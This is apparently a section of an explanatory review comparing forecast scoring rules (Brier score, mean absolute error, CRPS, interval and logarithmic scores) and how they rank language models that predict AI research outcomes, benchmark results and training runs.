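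### Predicting which research idea will win

Yes/no forecasts can also help researchers decide which experiments to run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The predictor gets descriptions of both methods, without results, and forecasts which one did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs, and in each pair at least one method was published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main predictor.

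The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes earlier papers. They asked about each test pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. The system chose the winner in 77% of the pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got about 51% with the same tool, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description is a little harsh, because guessing separately for each order would average only 25%. Guessing would average 50% only if the guesser chose the same idea both times.

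Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best specialist for each topic after seeing the results would have raised the human score to 27. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is modest evidence for a general advantage over experts.

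Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It was right on 21, or 63.6%. This test rules out memory of published results, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

These results are all accuracies, which treat a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast. A predictor who is right 77% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.23 by claiming certainty on every pair and 0.177 by always stating 77% confidence. Users deciding whether an experiment is worth running need to know which of these predictors they have.

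More recent models seem to do better without special training. Bansal and colleagues found that they predicted the direction of score changes with 69% to 82% accuracy. The task was different, and perhaps easier, because the models saw the code and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. The models predicted a new score without giving a probability, so their forecasts have no Brier score. But the researchers made a distinction similar to Murphy's, between how well the predictions separated good ideas from bad ones and whether the predicted changes were the right size. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, typically predicted a change only about 60% as large as the real one.

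Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) did measure Brier scores in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, comparing each pair on a single benchmark and leaving out near ties. After training on most of these pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose the winner in 77.1% of the 869 test pairs. GPT-5, without this training, chose the winner in 61.1%. The researchers used the same rule about order as Wen and colleagues.

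The Brier scores use each model's probabilities averaged over the two orders. A model that gives 90% to whichever idea comes first therefore averages 50% and scores 0.25. This helps explain how the untrained Qwen3 scored 0.251 while choosing the winner consistently in only 20% of pairs. Training reduced its Brier score to 0.168. Across the trained versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, another small model, scores ranged from 0.168 to 0.219, compared with 0.251 to 0.288 before training.

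Mule and colleagues cite the best version's Brier score as evidence that it has the best overall calibration, but by their separate measure, training made calibration worse. The average gap between Qwen3's confidence and its accuracy grew from 9.4 to 13.9 points. A gap of 13.9 points implies that calibration error contributes at least 0.139², or about 0.019, to the Brier score, so correcting the probabilities could lower the score from 0.168 to roughly 0.15 or less. The same calculation for the untrained model gives about 0.24. The score therefore improved because the trained model was better at telling winners from losers, by enough to outweigh its worse calibration.

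That ability didn't transfer well to other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same version of Qwen3 was right only 45.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 (46.0%).

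## Why can the two scores rank the same predictors differently?

A predictor can have the best mean absolute error (MAE) in a group and the worst Brier score. MAE usually measures errors in forecast percentages, while the Brier score measures errors in probabilities, and a predictor can be good at one kind of forecast and bad at the other. Even when both scores apply to the same probabilities, the Brier score squares each gap, so large gaps count more relative to small ones. Chance can also reverse the order when there are few questions, but the reversals in the examples below would persist over thousands of questions that followed the same pattern.

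### A small error on the wrong side of a threshold

Suppose two predictors forecast the accuracy of three models, and also give the probability that each model will score at least 50%.

| Result | At least 50%? | A's forecast | A's probability | B's forecast | B's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | yes | 48 | 40% | 71 | 90% |
| 52 | yes | 49 | 40% | 72 | 90% |
| 49 | no | 52 | 60% | 29 | 10% |

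A misses every result by 3 points and B misses every result by 20, so A has a much better MAE. But A's forecasts are on the wrong side of 50% each time, and B's are on the right side, so B has the better Brier score, 0.1² = 0.01 compared with A's 0.6² = 0.36.

Both predictors' probabilities are consistent with their expected scores. Someone who expects a score of 48% should think that 50% or more is somewhat unlikely, and someone who expects 71% should think it very likely. The answer to the yes/no question changes between a score of 49% and one of 51%, but not between 51% and 71%.

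The predictors' order on the Brier score can change with the threshold. Suppose each predictor's beliefs follow bell curves that fit the numbers in the table, and the question is whether each model will score at least 30%. A would answer nearly 100% every time. B would answer nearly 100% twice, but only about 48% for the third model, which B expected to score 29%. All three models did score at least 30%, so A's Brier score would be almost 0 and B's about 0.09, which would put A ahead on both scores.

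Deadlines work the same way as thresholds. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) told several language models that the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked them when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A forecast of June would have been only a month late, but it would have implied the wrong answer to "Will the record reach 83% by the end of May?"

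### The same point forecasts with different confidence

Now suppose that two predictors give identical point forecasts, so their MAE is the same. They also answer ten yes/no questions, choose the same side each time, and are right on seven. One of them always gives 70% to the chosen side and the other always gives 95%. Their Brier scores are

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 and
0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725.

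The confident predictor has a worse Brier score than someone who always says 50%. If the confident predictor's point forecasts had each been one point closer to the results, that predictor would have led on MAE but still trailed on the Brier score.

Two predictors can make the same point forecast but give different probabilities of passing a threshold. Suppose both forecast a score of 60% and the threshold is 50%. If one predictor's belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 19 points, the chance of passing is 70%. If the other's has a standard deviation of 6 points, the chance is 95%.

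Saying 95% gives a better Brier score than saying 70% if the predictor is right more than 82.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two probabilities. The predictor who says 70% would therefore win with eight right answers out of ten, and the one who says 95% would win with nine. Their MAE would be equal in every case.

### The right total from the wrong items

Item forecasts can add up to an accurate total even if they give no useful information about individual items. Suppose a model solves 50 of a benchmark's 100 items. Predictor A gives every item a probability of 50%. A's expected total is 50, which is correct, but its Brier score is 0.25. Predictor B gives 90% to each item the model solves and 30% to each of the others. B's expected total is 45 + 15 = 60, which is 10 points too high, but its Brier score is lower, at (50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.05.

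A is better for someone who only wants the benchmark score, but B is much better for someone who wants to know which items the model will fail, for example to choose items for a harder test.

The reversal happens because errors in opposite directions cancel when added, but their squares don't. A was 50 points too low on half of the items and 50 too high on the other half, so its errors cancel. B was 10 points too low on half and 30 too high on the other half, so its forecasts were 10 points too high on average.

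A good Brier score on the items does limit the error in the total. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so the error in the predicted accuracy, written as a fraction, is at most the square root of the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.05, B's predicted accuracy could be off by at most about 22 percentage points. An accurate total doesn't guarantee a good Brier score, since A predicted the total perfectly with a Brier score no better than a coin flip's.

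A model's total accuracy can stay almost the same even when many of its individual answers change. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 256 medical exam questions. They compared its answers before and after training on four unrelated tests, with 512 items from each. On average over two training runs, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Nearly 150 of the 2,048 items changed, but average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, or about one item.

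Suppose a predictor had been certain that every item would keep its earlier result. Its implied forecast of average accuracy would have been off by only 0.05 points, but its Brier score for the items would have been about 0.072, because 7.17% of its forecasts would have been certain and wrong.

### Why absolute error is a bad score for probabilities

The two scores can also rank predictors differently when both are applied to the same probabilities. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. One predictor forecasts 30%, and another always forecasts 0%.

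| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 0% | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.30 |

The honest predictor wins on the Brier score and loses on absolute error. In general, if the event has probability q and the predictor says p, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q).

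If q is below one half, every increase in p increases the expected absolute error, so the best forecast is 0%. If q is above one half, the best forecast is 100%. Absolute error is an improper score for probabilities because it rewards predictors for claiming more certainty than they have.

The two scores can rank the same predictors differently because absolute error rewards forecasting the median and squared error rewards forecasting the mean. For an event with a 30% chance, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.3, the probability itself. Someone who wants honest probabilities therefore needs squared error, even if absolute error is a reasonable score for the same predictor's forecasts of benchmark percentages.

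Hoessly points out that under the Brier score, a forecast closer to the true probability always has a better expected score than one further away. Absolute error lacks this property. In the example, a forecast of 0% is 30 points from the true probability, yet it has a better expected absolute error than a forecast of 29%, which is 1 point away.

A league table based on absolute error would therefore put a predictor who dismissed every 30% risk above one who stated each risk correctly.

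### How far apart the scores can be

When both scores apply to the same probabilities, each one limits the other:

Brier score ≤ MAE ≤ √(Brier score).

The Brier score is never larger than the MAE because every gap is between 0 and 1, and squaring such a number can't make it larger. The two scores are equal when every forecast is 0% or 100%. The Brier score is never smaller than the square of the MAE because the difference between them is the variance of the gaps, which can't be negative. The Brier score equals the square of the MAE when all the gaps are the same size.

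The AI Digest survey's median yes/no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.2575. The square root of that score, 0.507, is the upper limit for their MAE. Their MAE was 0.483, close to the limit because the three gaps between forecast and outcome were fairly similar.

These limits determine which of two predictors has the lower MAE only when one has a far lower Brier score. A predictor with a Brier score of 0.04 has an MAE of at most 0.2, and one with a Brier score of 0.25 has an MAE of at least 0.25, so the first must do better on both. But if the first predictor's Brier score is 0.16, its MAE could be anything from 0.16 to 0.40, and the second's could be anything from 0.25 to 0.50, so either could have the lower MAE.

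The limits also don't relate the MAE of percentage forecasts to the Brier score of yes/no forecasts. In the threshold example, predictor A had an MAE of 3 points, or 0.03, and a Brier score of 0.36.

### What the user does with a probability

The choice between the scores can also depend on how people use the forecasts. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) shows that absolute error and the Brier score each measure the average loss of a different kind of user.

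Suppose a user has to decide whether to prepare for an event. The user loses 2c by preparing needlessly and 2(1 − c) by being caught unprepared, where c is between 0 and 1 and varies from user to user. (The factor of 2 makes each loss average 1.) A user who trusts a forecast of p should prepare when p is greater than c. If the event happens, the users with c above p are unprepared, and the loss averaged over all values of c is (1 − p)². If the event doesn't happen, the users with c below p have prepared needlessly, and the average loss is p². These are the two possible Brier scores of the forecast.

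Suppose instead that users ignore their costs and pick the threshold for preparing at random. If the event happens, a share 1 − p of them are unprepared and lose 1 on average, so the average loss across all users is 1 − p. If it doesn't happen, the average loss is p. These average losses equal the absolute errors. The Brier score therefore measures how useful the probabilities are to people who weigh their costs, which is a good reason to prefer it. This result assumes that all values of c are equally common. If most users fear a missed warning much more than a false alarm, neither average describes their losses well.

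A third kind of user, who needs cases put in order of likelihood, can reverse the ranking again. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two statistical models on the same data. The first has a Brier score of 0.33 and the second has a better score of 0.24, but the first is better at ordering cases. Given one case where the event happened and one where it didn't, the first model gives the higher probability to the case where it happened 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the second.

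Users who compared the stated probabilities with their costs would lose 0.328 on average with the first model and 0.231 with the second. Users who looked only at the order of the cases, and let their costs determine what share to flag, would lose 0.188 with the first model and 0.248 with the second. The second measure is one of ranking, not MAE, but the example shows that which predictor is better depends on the decision.

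### Predicting the results of training experiments

Studies of AI forecasts often report MAE alongside a measure of whether the predictor put the results in the right order. Like the Brier score, and for similar reasons, this measure can rank predictors differently than MAE does.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a proposed change to an AI system or its training would improve the result. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings to measure the actual effects. In one test, the predictor received records of 244 experiments on four small language models and predicted the effects of 71 changes to a fifth. The researchers measured the results in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text.

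For the target model OLMo3-190M, adding the records worsened the MAE from 0.00794 to 0.00856 but improved the rank correlation, which is 1 when predictions and results are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, from 0.72 to 0.78. The evidence that the rank correlation improved is weak, since the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.07 to +0.18. The records improved both measures for the other four target models.

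The ranking also reversed between Claude and a simple statistical method that finds the most similar past experiments and predicts their median result. This method had an MAE of 5.45 points when predicting how changes in training would affect a model's programming score, compared with 5.98 for Claude without records. But its rank correlation was only 0.29, compared with 0.48 for Claude. The researchers had tuned the method to minimize MAE on past experiments, which may help explain its lower MAE here.

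A predictor can have a lower MAE and a higher rank correlation than another and still make worse choices. In tests of how to make a language model generate text faster, Claude with past records had an MAE of 1.34 tokens per second and a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 13.18 and 0.62 for the look-up method. Wang and colleagues then had each predictor choose three of 16 possible changes, and compared the best of the three with the best of all 16. On average, Claude's best choice was 2.53 tokens per second slower than the best of all 16, and the look-up method's was 1.62 slower.

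The way the experiments were scored may explain the difference. A change that damaged text quality too much counted as a speed of zero. Predicting these failures correctly could greatly reduce the MAE without helping to pick the best of the changes that worked.

Predictors can also rank differently on MAE and on how well they help decide which training runs to continue. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first 20% of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. They compared each predictor's MAE with that of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. They also tested whether the forecasts could save computing time by showing which runs to stop early. Across the language models, success on these two tests was only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

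Suppose three runs end with losses of 2.8, 2.9 and 3.0, where lower is better. One predictor forecasts 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Its MAE is 0.2, but it ranks the runs correctly, so someone using it would continue the best run. Another predictor forecasts 2.9 for all three. Its MAE is only 0.07, but its forecasts can't help anyone choose between the runs. In a simulation, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that an error shared by a whole group of runs makes the MAE worse without changing their order.

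The language model GPT-5.6 Sol removed about two thirds of the baseline's error both on pretraining runs, which build a model from scratch, and on fine-tuning runs, which adapt an existing one. Its forecasts helped to choose which pretraining runs to continue. Continuing only its first choice in each group gave a final loss that differed from the group's best by at most 1% of the group's range. For choosing among fine-tuning runs, its forecasts were no better than continuing the runs that were ahead at the 20% mark.

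### EvalCast: small differences in error, large differences in order

EvalCast, the set of published scores collected by Park and colleagues, includes a test of whether a predictor's forecasts put two results in the right order. Both results come from the same paper and share a dataset, target model, performance measure and prompting method, but they cover different parts of the dataset, such as an easy section and a hard one. Random guessing would be right half of the time.

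GPT-5 ranked above Qwen3-32B on both measures. Its MAE was 4 to 5 points lower (about 15 versus 20), and its accuracy on pairs was nearly 20 percentage points higher. Someone who saw only the MAEs could easily underestimate how much more useful GPT-5 would be for deciding which of two planned tests will be harder.

The results for 2023–2024 do contain reversals. Always guessing the average of all the results gave an MAE of 21.4, which was better than three of the language-model predictors, with MAEs from 22.4 to 23.5. A constant guess can't put any two results in order. The three language models' forecasts had correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 with the results, so they contained real information about which scores would be high or low. (This correlation compares the values themselves and not just their ranks.)

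Similarly, averaging the results of the most similar tasks gave a better MAE than Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts (19.9 against 22.4) but a lower correlation (0.30 against 0.44). A predictor can have a worse MAE despite a higher correlation if its forecasts are generally too high or too low, or spread too widely. Someone with a few known results could correct much of that error, but no correction can make a constant guess show which results will be higher.

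### CUSP: one set of events in several formats

Wu and colleagues tested whether the form of a question matters by asking about the same events in different forms. Their question set, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. About a quarter of the advances are in AI, including new records on leaderboards such as GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The yes/no questions are about whether something will be achieved by a certain date, the multiple-choice questions are about which method will achieve it, and the date questions are about when it will happen. The score for a date is e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer gets 1 and an answer a year off gets 0.30.

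The table gives the results for events after each model's training cutoff. Higher is better in every column.

| Predictor | Yes/no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 0.178 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 0.336 |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 0.500 |

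The models' order changes a great deal with the type of question. Llama 3.3 was last on both yes/no and multiple-choice questions but first on dates by a wide margin. GPT-5.4 was far ahead on multiple choice but below 50% on yes/no questions. The yes/no results deserve little weight, because the models were all close to guessing and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The rankings on multiple choice and dates differ much more clearly, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 across the six models.

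Llama did well on dates, but probably not because it was best at predicting the pace of science. All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, and Llama's predictions were less late than the others', by about five months on average. Always giving the average date of the events would have scored 0.578 on Llama's questions, better than Llama did.

The models also answered different sets of questions because their training ended at different times, but this is unlikely to explain Llama's lead. Always giving the average date would have scored 0.857 on GPT-5.4's questions, so those dates were closer together and should have been easier to guess.

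The columns show other measures, but the researchers also calculated the MAE and Brier score for some of the models on a random sample of 500 events. They reported separate Brier scores for the original claims, which all came true, and for altered versions, which did not. Each Brier score below is an average of the scores for events before and after the model's training cutoff, weighted by the number of events.

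| Predictor | MAE of dates, in months | Brier score, original claims | Brier score, altered claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20.4 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

GPT-5.4 had a much worse MAE than Claude but a better Brier score on the original claims. On the altered claims, the order of the models' Brier scores was reversed. A model that tends to say yes does better on the original claims, which are all true, and worse on the altered claims, which are all false, so neither set alone is a fair test. When the two sets are weighted equally, the three models' Brier scores are between 0.29 and 0.31, which is too close for a meaningful ranking and worse than always saying 50%. Many of the events happened before the models' training ended, including 377 of the 500 for GPT-5.4, so these results partly reflect memory.

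Two scores for the same date forecasts can disagree too. On this sample, GPT-5.4 had a better date score than GPT-4o (0.275 compared with 0.183) but a worse MAE (38.8 months compared with 34.5). The difference in MAE is small enough to be chance, but a real reversal is possible because the two scores penalize large errors differently. Forecasts five and ten years off both get a date score of almost zero, but the second adds twice as much to the MAE. A predictor who is often close and occasionally off by decades can therefore have a good date score and a very high MAE.

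These rankings all combine eight areas of science, so they are only indirect evidence about benchmark forecasts. The models predicted dates especially well in AI, with an average score of 0.481 compared with 0.198 in chemistry. On multiple-choice questions, AI was one of the hardest fields, with a score of 53.4%. The models seem to have had a better idea of when AI advances would come than of how researchers would achieve them.

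### When different measures agree

Different measures often rank predictors in the same order. Bansal and colleagues counted how often each of their five language models correctly predicted the direction of a score change. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain.

| Predictor | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
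| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Both measures rank the models in the same order, although neither is an MAE or a Brier score. So does a third measure, how close the predicted changes were to the right size. The measures are more likely to agree here because the models differed so much. Claude Opus 5.5's R² was nearly four times Kimi K3's, and it was higher on each of the eight tasks.

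Like any yes/no question with a threshold, the direction measure is less reliable for results near the threshold, which here is zero. Many of the changes had almost no effect, so their direction could depend on how the data happened to be split between training and testing. All five models were right more often when the researchers left out the smallest effects.

The scores also agreed when Wu and colleagues compared people with GPT-4o on 100 AI advances, giving both the same background information. People did better in all three formats. They answered 73.0% of the yes/no questions and 67.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40.0% for GPT-4o, and their date score was 0.65, compared with 0.54. The events had already happened, and although participants were told to skip any they recognized, some may have remembered more than they realized, which could have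 inflated their lead in every format.

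## Is there one score that covers both kinds of forecast?

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers both. It applies to forecasts that spread probability over every possible result, and lower scores are better. It equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, and the Brier score when the event is yes/no. James Matheson and Robert Winkler proposed it in 1976, and Pic and colleagues call it the most popular score for weather forecasts of a single quantity.

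### Adding up Brier scores over every threshold

A predictor who spreads probability over a model's possible scores also states, in effect, how likely the result is to be at or below 10%, at or below 50%, and so on. CRPS takes the Brier score of each of these yes/no forecasts and adds them up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here z is the threshold and y is the result. F(z) is the forecast's probability of a result at or below z. The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the result is at or below the threshold and 0 if it isn't, so the bracket is the usual gap between a probability and an outcome. The integral sums the squared gaps over thin slices of the scale, with each squared gap multiplied by the width of its slice, dz. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the total is in percentage points.

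In practice, a few thresholds are often enough. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) divides rainfall into ten bins and multiplies the squared gap in each bin by the bin's width.

Suppose a predictor gives half of its probability to a score of 40 and half to 60. For every threshold from 40 up to 60, it gives a 50% chance that the result is at or below the threshold. Whether the result is 40 or 60, the squared gap at each of these thresholds is 0.25. The other thresholds add nothing, because the predictor was certain about them and right. The CRPS is therefore 0.25 × 20 = 5 points in both cases, while a point forecast of 50 misses by 10.

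CRPS, unlike absolute error, doesn't reward a predictor for leaving out a possible jump. In the earlier example, the record had a 60% chance of staying at 40 and a 40% chance of jumping to 80, and the best point forecast had an expected error of 16. A predictor who gives both outcomes their true probabilities has an expected CRPS of 9.6.

### What absolute error assumes

A point forecast puts all of its probability on one number, so it gives either a 0% or a 100% chance that the result will exceed any given threshold. Its Brier score at each threshold is then either 0 or 1. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for OSWorld was 60%, and the outcome was 72.6%. Treated as certain, this forecast is wrong at every threshold from 60% up to 72.6% and right at all the others. A Brier score of 1 across 12.6 percentage points adds up to 12.6, which is the absolute error. Mean absolute error is therefore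 the Brier score, summed over all thresholds, of a predictor who claims to be certain.

For a yes/no event, the result is either 0 or 1. A predictor who gives yes a 30% chance puts 70% on the result being at or below any threshold from 0 to just below 1. The squared gap at each of these thresholds is 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does. The thresholds cover a length of 1, so the CRPS equals this squared gap, which is also the Brier score.

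The two scores can rank forecasts differently because a Brier score for "at least 50%" depends on only one of the thresholds that absolute error adds up. A 3-point miss can therefore get a worse Brier score than a 20-point miss. Absolute error is a bad score for probabilities because it treats a forecast of 30% as a claim that the result will certainly be 0.3, which is impossible for a yes/no event.

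### Scoring a list of guesses

Pic and colleagues also give a formula that is often easier to calculate:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the expected value. The first term is the expected absolute error of one draw. The second subtracts half the expected distance between two draws, which is zero for a point forecast. In the example with 40 and 60, the expected error and the expected distance are both 10, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5.

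*Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) applies this formula to sets of simulations, but it works for any list of numbers. Suppose five people forecast 50, 55, 60, 65 and 95, and the result is 70. Their average error is 15. The average distance between two forecasts, including each forecast's zero distance from itself, is 16. The group's CRPS is the average error minus half that distance, or 15 − 8 = 7, compared with an error of 10 for the median forecast.

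The list can also be one language model's repeated answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model according to the CRPS of a batch of its answers. Scoring each answer separately by squared error would not reward the model for representing its uncertainty.

### Quantile, interval and logarithmic scores

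Some alternatives need only a few numbers from the predictor. A quantile is a value that the result has a stated probability of falling below, so the median is the 50% quantile. If a predictor gives 80 as the 90% quantile, the quantile score is 0.1 for each point that the result falls below 80 and 0.9 for each point above it. A result of 70 therefore scores 1 and a result of 90 scores 9, where lower is better. With these unequal penalties, predictors get the best expected score by reporting the 90% quantile they actually believe, just as equal penalties make the median the best forecast under absolute error. The CRPS is twice the average of the quantile scores over all probabilities.

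The interval score, which Winkler proposed in 1972, applies to a range from l to u:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the result falls outside the range.

Here α is the probability that the predictor leaves outside the interval, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval. An 80% interval from 50 to 70 scores 20 if it contains the result. If the result is 75, the interval scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, while a wider interval from 40 to 80 would have scored 40. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents' financial forecasts, uses this score for 80% intervals and the Brier score for yes/no outcomes.

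Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the result, is a simpler measure but easy to manipulate. A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by answering "0 to 100" on four questions out of five and giving an impossible range on the fifth.

The logarithmic score for a numeric forecast depends only on the probability density at the result (the probability per unit of the scale at that point), so probability placed near the result doesn't improve the score. If a predictor gives half of its probability to 40 and half to 60 and the result is 50, the CRPS is 5, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite because the forecast gave 50 no probability.

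The logarithmic score also penalizes confident misses severely on yes/no questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithmic score, and its *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Forecasting 99.9% instead of 99% reduces the penalty by only 0.009 if the event happens, but increases it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The Brier score for a miss would rise only from 0.980 to 0.998. Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every numeric forecast to prevent extreme penalties.

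All of these scores are proper, but they can have different effects in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, on yes/no news questions with five strictly proper scores as rewards, including the Brier and logarithmic scores. Most of the trained versions improved on the original model, but their strengths and weaknesses differed.

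### Language models' intervals are too narrow

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 language models on 1,000 numeric questions from the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search an archive of earlier articles and had to give a 90% interval for each answer. Every model's intervals contained the true answer well under 90% of the time, from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

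The researchers also calculated interval scores, which ranked the models somewhat differently. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 (74.6% compared with 75.3%) but a clearly better interval score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals contained only 68.0% of the results despite being wide, and coverage alone would not have shown their width.

These interval scores use the logarithms of the numbers, so that questions with answers in the millions don't dominate the average. A miss by a factor of two then gets the same penalty whatever the size of the answer. Using logarithms would be a problem for very hard benchmarks, where a model may score zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

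Naming a confidence level in the instructions helped. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without specifying a level, coverage fell to 68.2% and the interval score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. But models didn't widen their intervals enough when asked for more confidence. For the three models they tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) reports an even weaker response from small, inexpensive models, whose coverage stayed roughly constant as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%.

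The intervals were still somewhat informative, because all 11 models in QuantSightBench tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were less accurate. None of the reported results are specifically about forecasts of AI benchmark scores, where a fixed scale from 0 to 100 might make overconfidence less harmful.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for full distributions. Its 178 questions test estimation rather than forecasting, because they concern averages in existing datasets, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The paper compared each model's CRPS with that of a statistical baseline that had seen five random examples from the relevant group. The CRPS of OpenAI's o4-mini was 1.01 times the baseline's for company finance, 1.17 times for health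 and 2.42 times for salaries. Of the six models, only o3-mini beat the baseline in any field, with a ratio of 0.99 for company finance.

Renda and colleagues present CRPS as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on how close the distribution is to the answer, so a high CRPS doesn't by itself show overconfidence. They also report the MAE of each distribution's mean, although the median minimizes expected absolute error.

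### Metaculus's questions about AI

Metaculus has used both scores to analyze its own forecasts about AI. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and moves the combined forecast toward the extremes. The baseline assigns 50% to every yes/no question and an even spread of probability over the permitted range to every numeric question.

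| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction was better than the Community Prediction on yes/no questions and slightly worse on numeric ones. One of the analysts says the two were roughly equal on CRPS, but that the Community Prediction did better on the logarithmic score. The community had been overconfident on the numeric questions where it did worst, and moving its forecasts toward the extremes increased that overconfidence. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence much more than CRPS does.

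Metaculus concluded that forecasters did better on numeric questions than on yes/no questions. The raw scores are weak support for this. Metaculus rescaled every numeric range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS an average of Brier scores over all thresholds, including easy ones far from any plausible result. A wider range would add easy thresholds and lower the score. Comparing forecasts with the baselines is fairer and also supports the conclusion. The Community Prediction removed 44% of the baseline's error on numeric questions and 17% on yes/no questions.

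In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of AI forecasting bots with ten of its best human forecasters, using a measure based on the logarithmic score. The bots were ahead by an average of 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions and behind by 2.51 on 63 yes/no questions. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been behind by 23.2 points on numeric questions and 14.8 on yes/no questions. Metaculus warns that there are too few questions of each type to support firm conclusions.

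### The costs of using CRPS

CRPS needs a full distribution from every predictor, which many datasets lack. The AI Digest survey collected medians and some 80% intervals, so calculating its respondents' CRPS would require guessing the rest of each distribution. Distributions are also harder to get from language models than single numbers are. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tournaments and related research, reports that several winning developers found the standard bot's handling of numeric questions inadequate. One reported success after asking the model for a mean and standard deviation instead of percentiles.

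Comparing one predictor's CRPS with another's MAE can be misleading. GPT-5's MAE of 14.7 in the EvalCast study by Park and colleagues is also its CRPS if each forecast is treated as certain. If its errors followed bell curves and it had stated their correct widths, its expected CRPS would have been about 29% lower, or 10.4, with the same central forecasts. Another predictor with a CRPS of 12 might therefore look better than GPT-5 only because it could express uncertainty.

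CRPS also keeps the units of the benchmark, so a CRPS in percentage points can't be averaged with one in months or hours.

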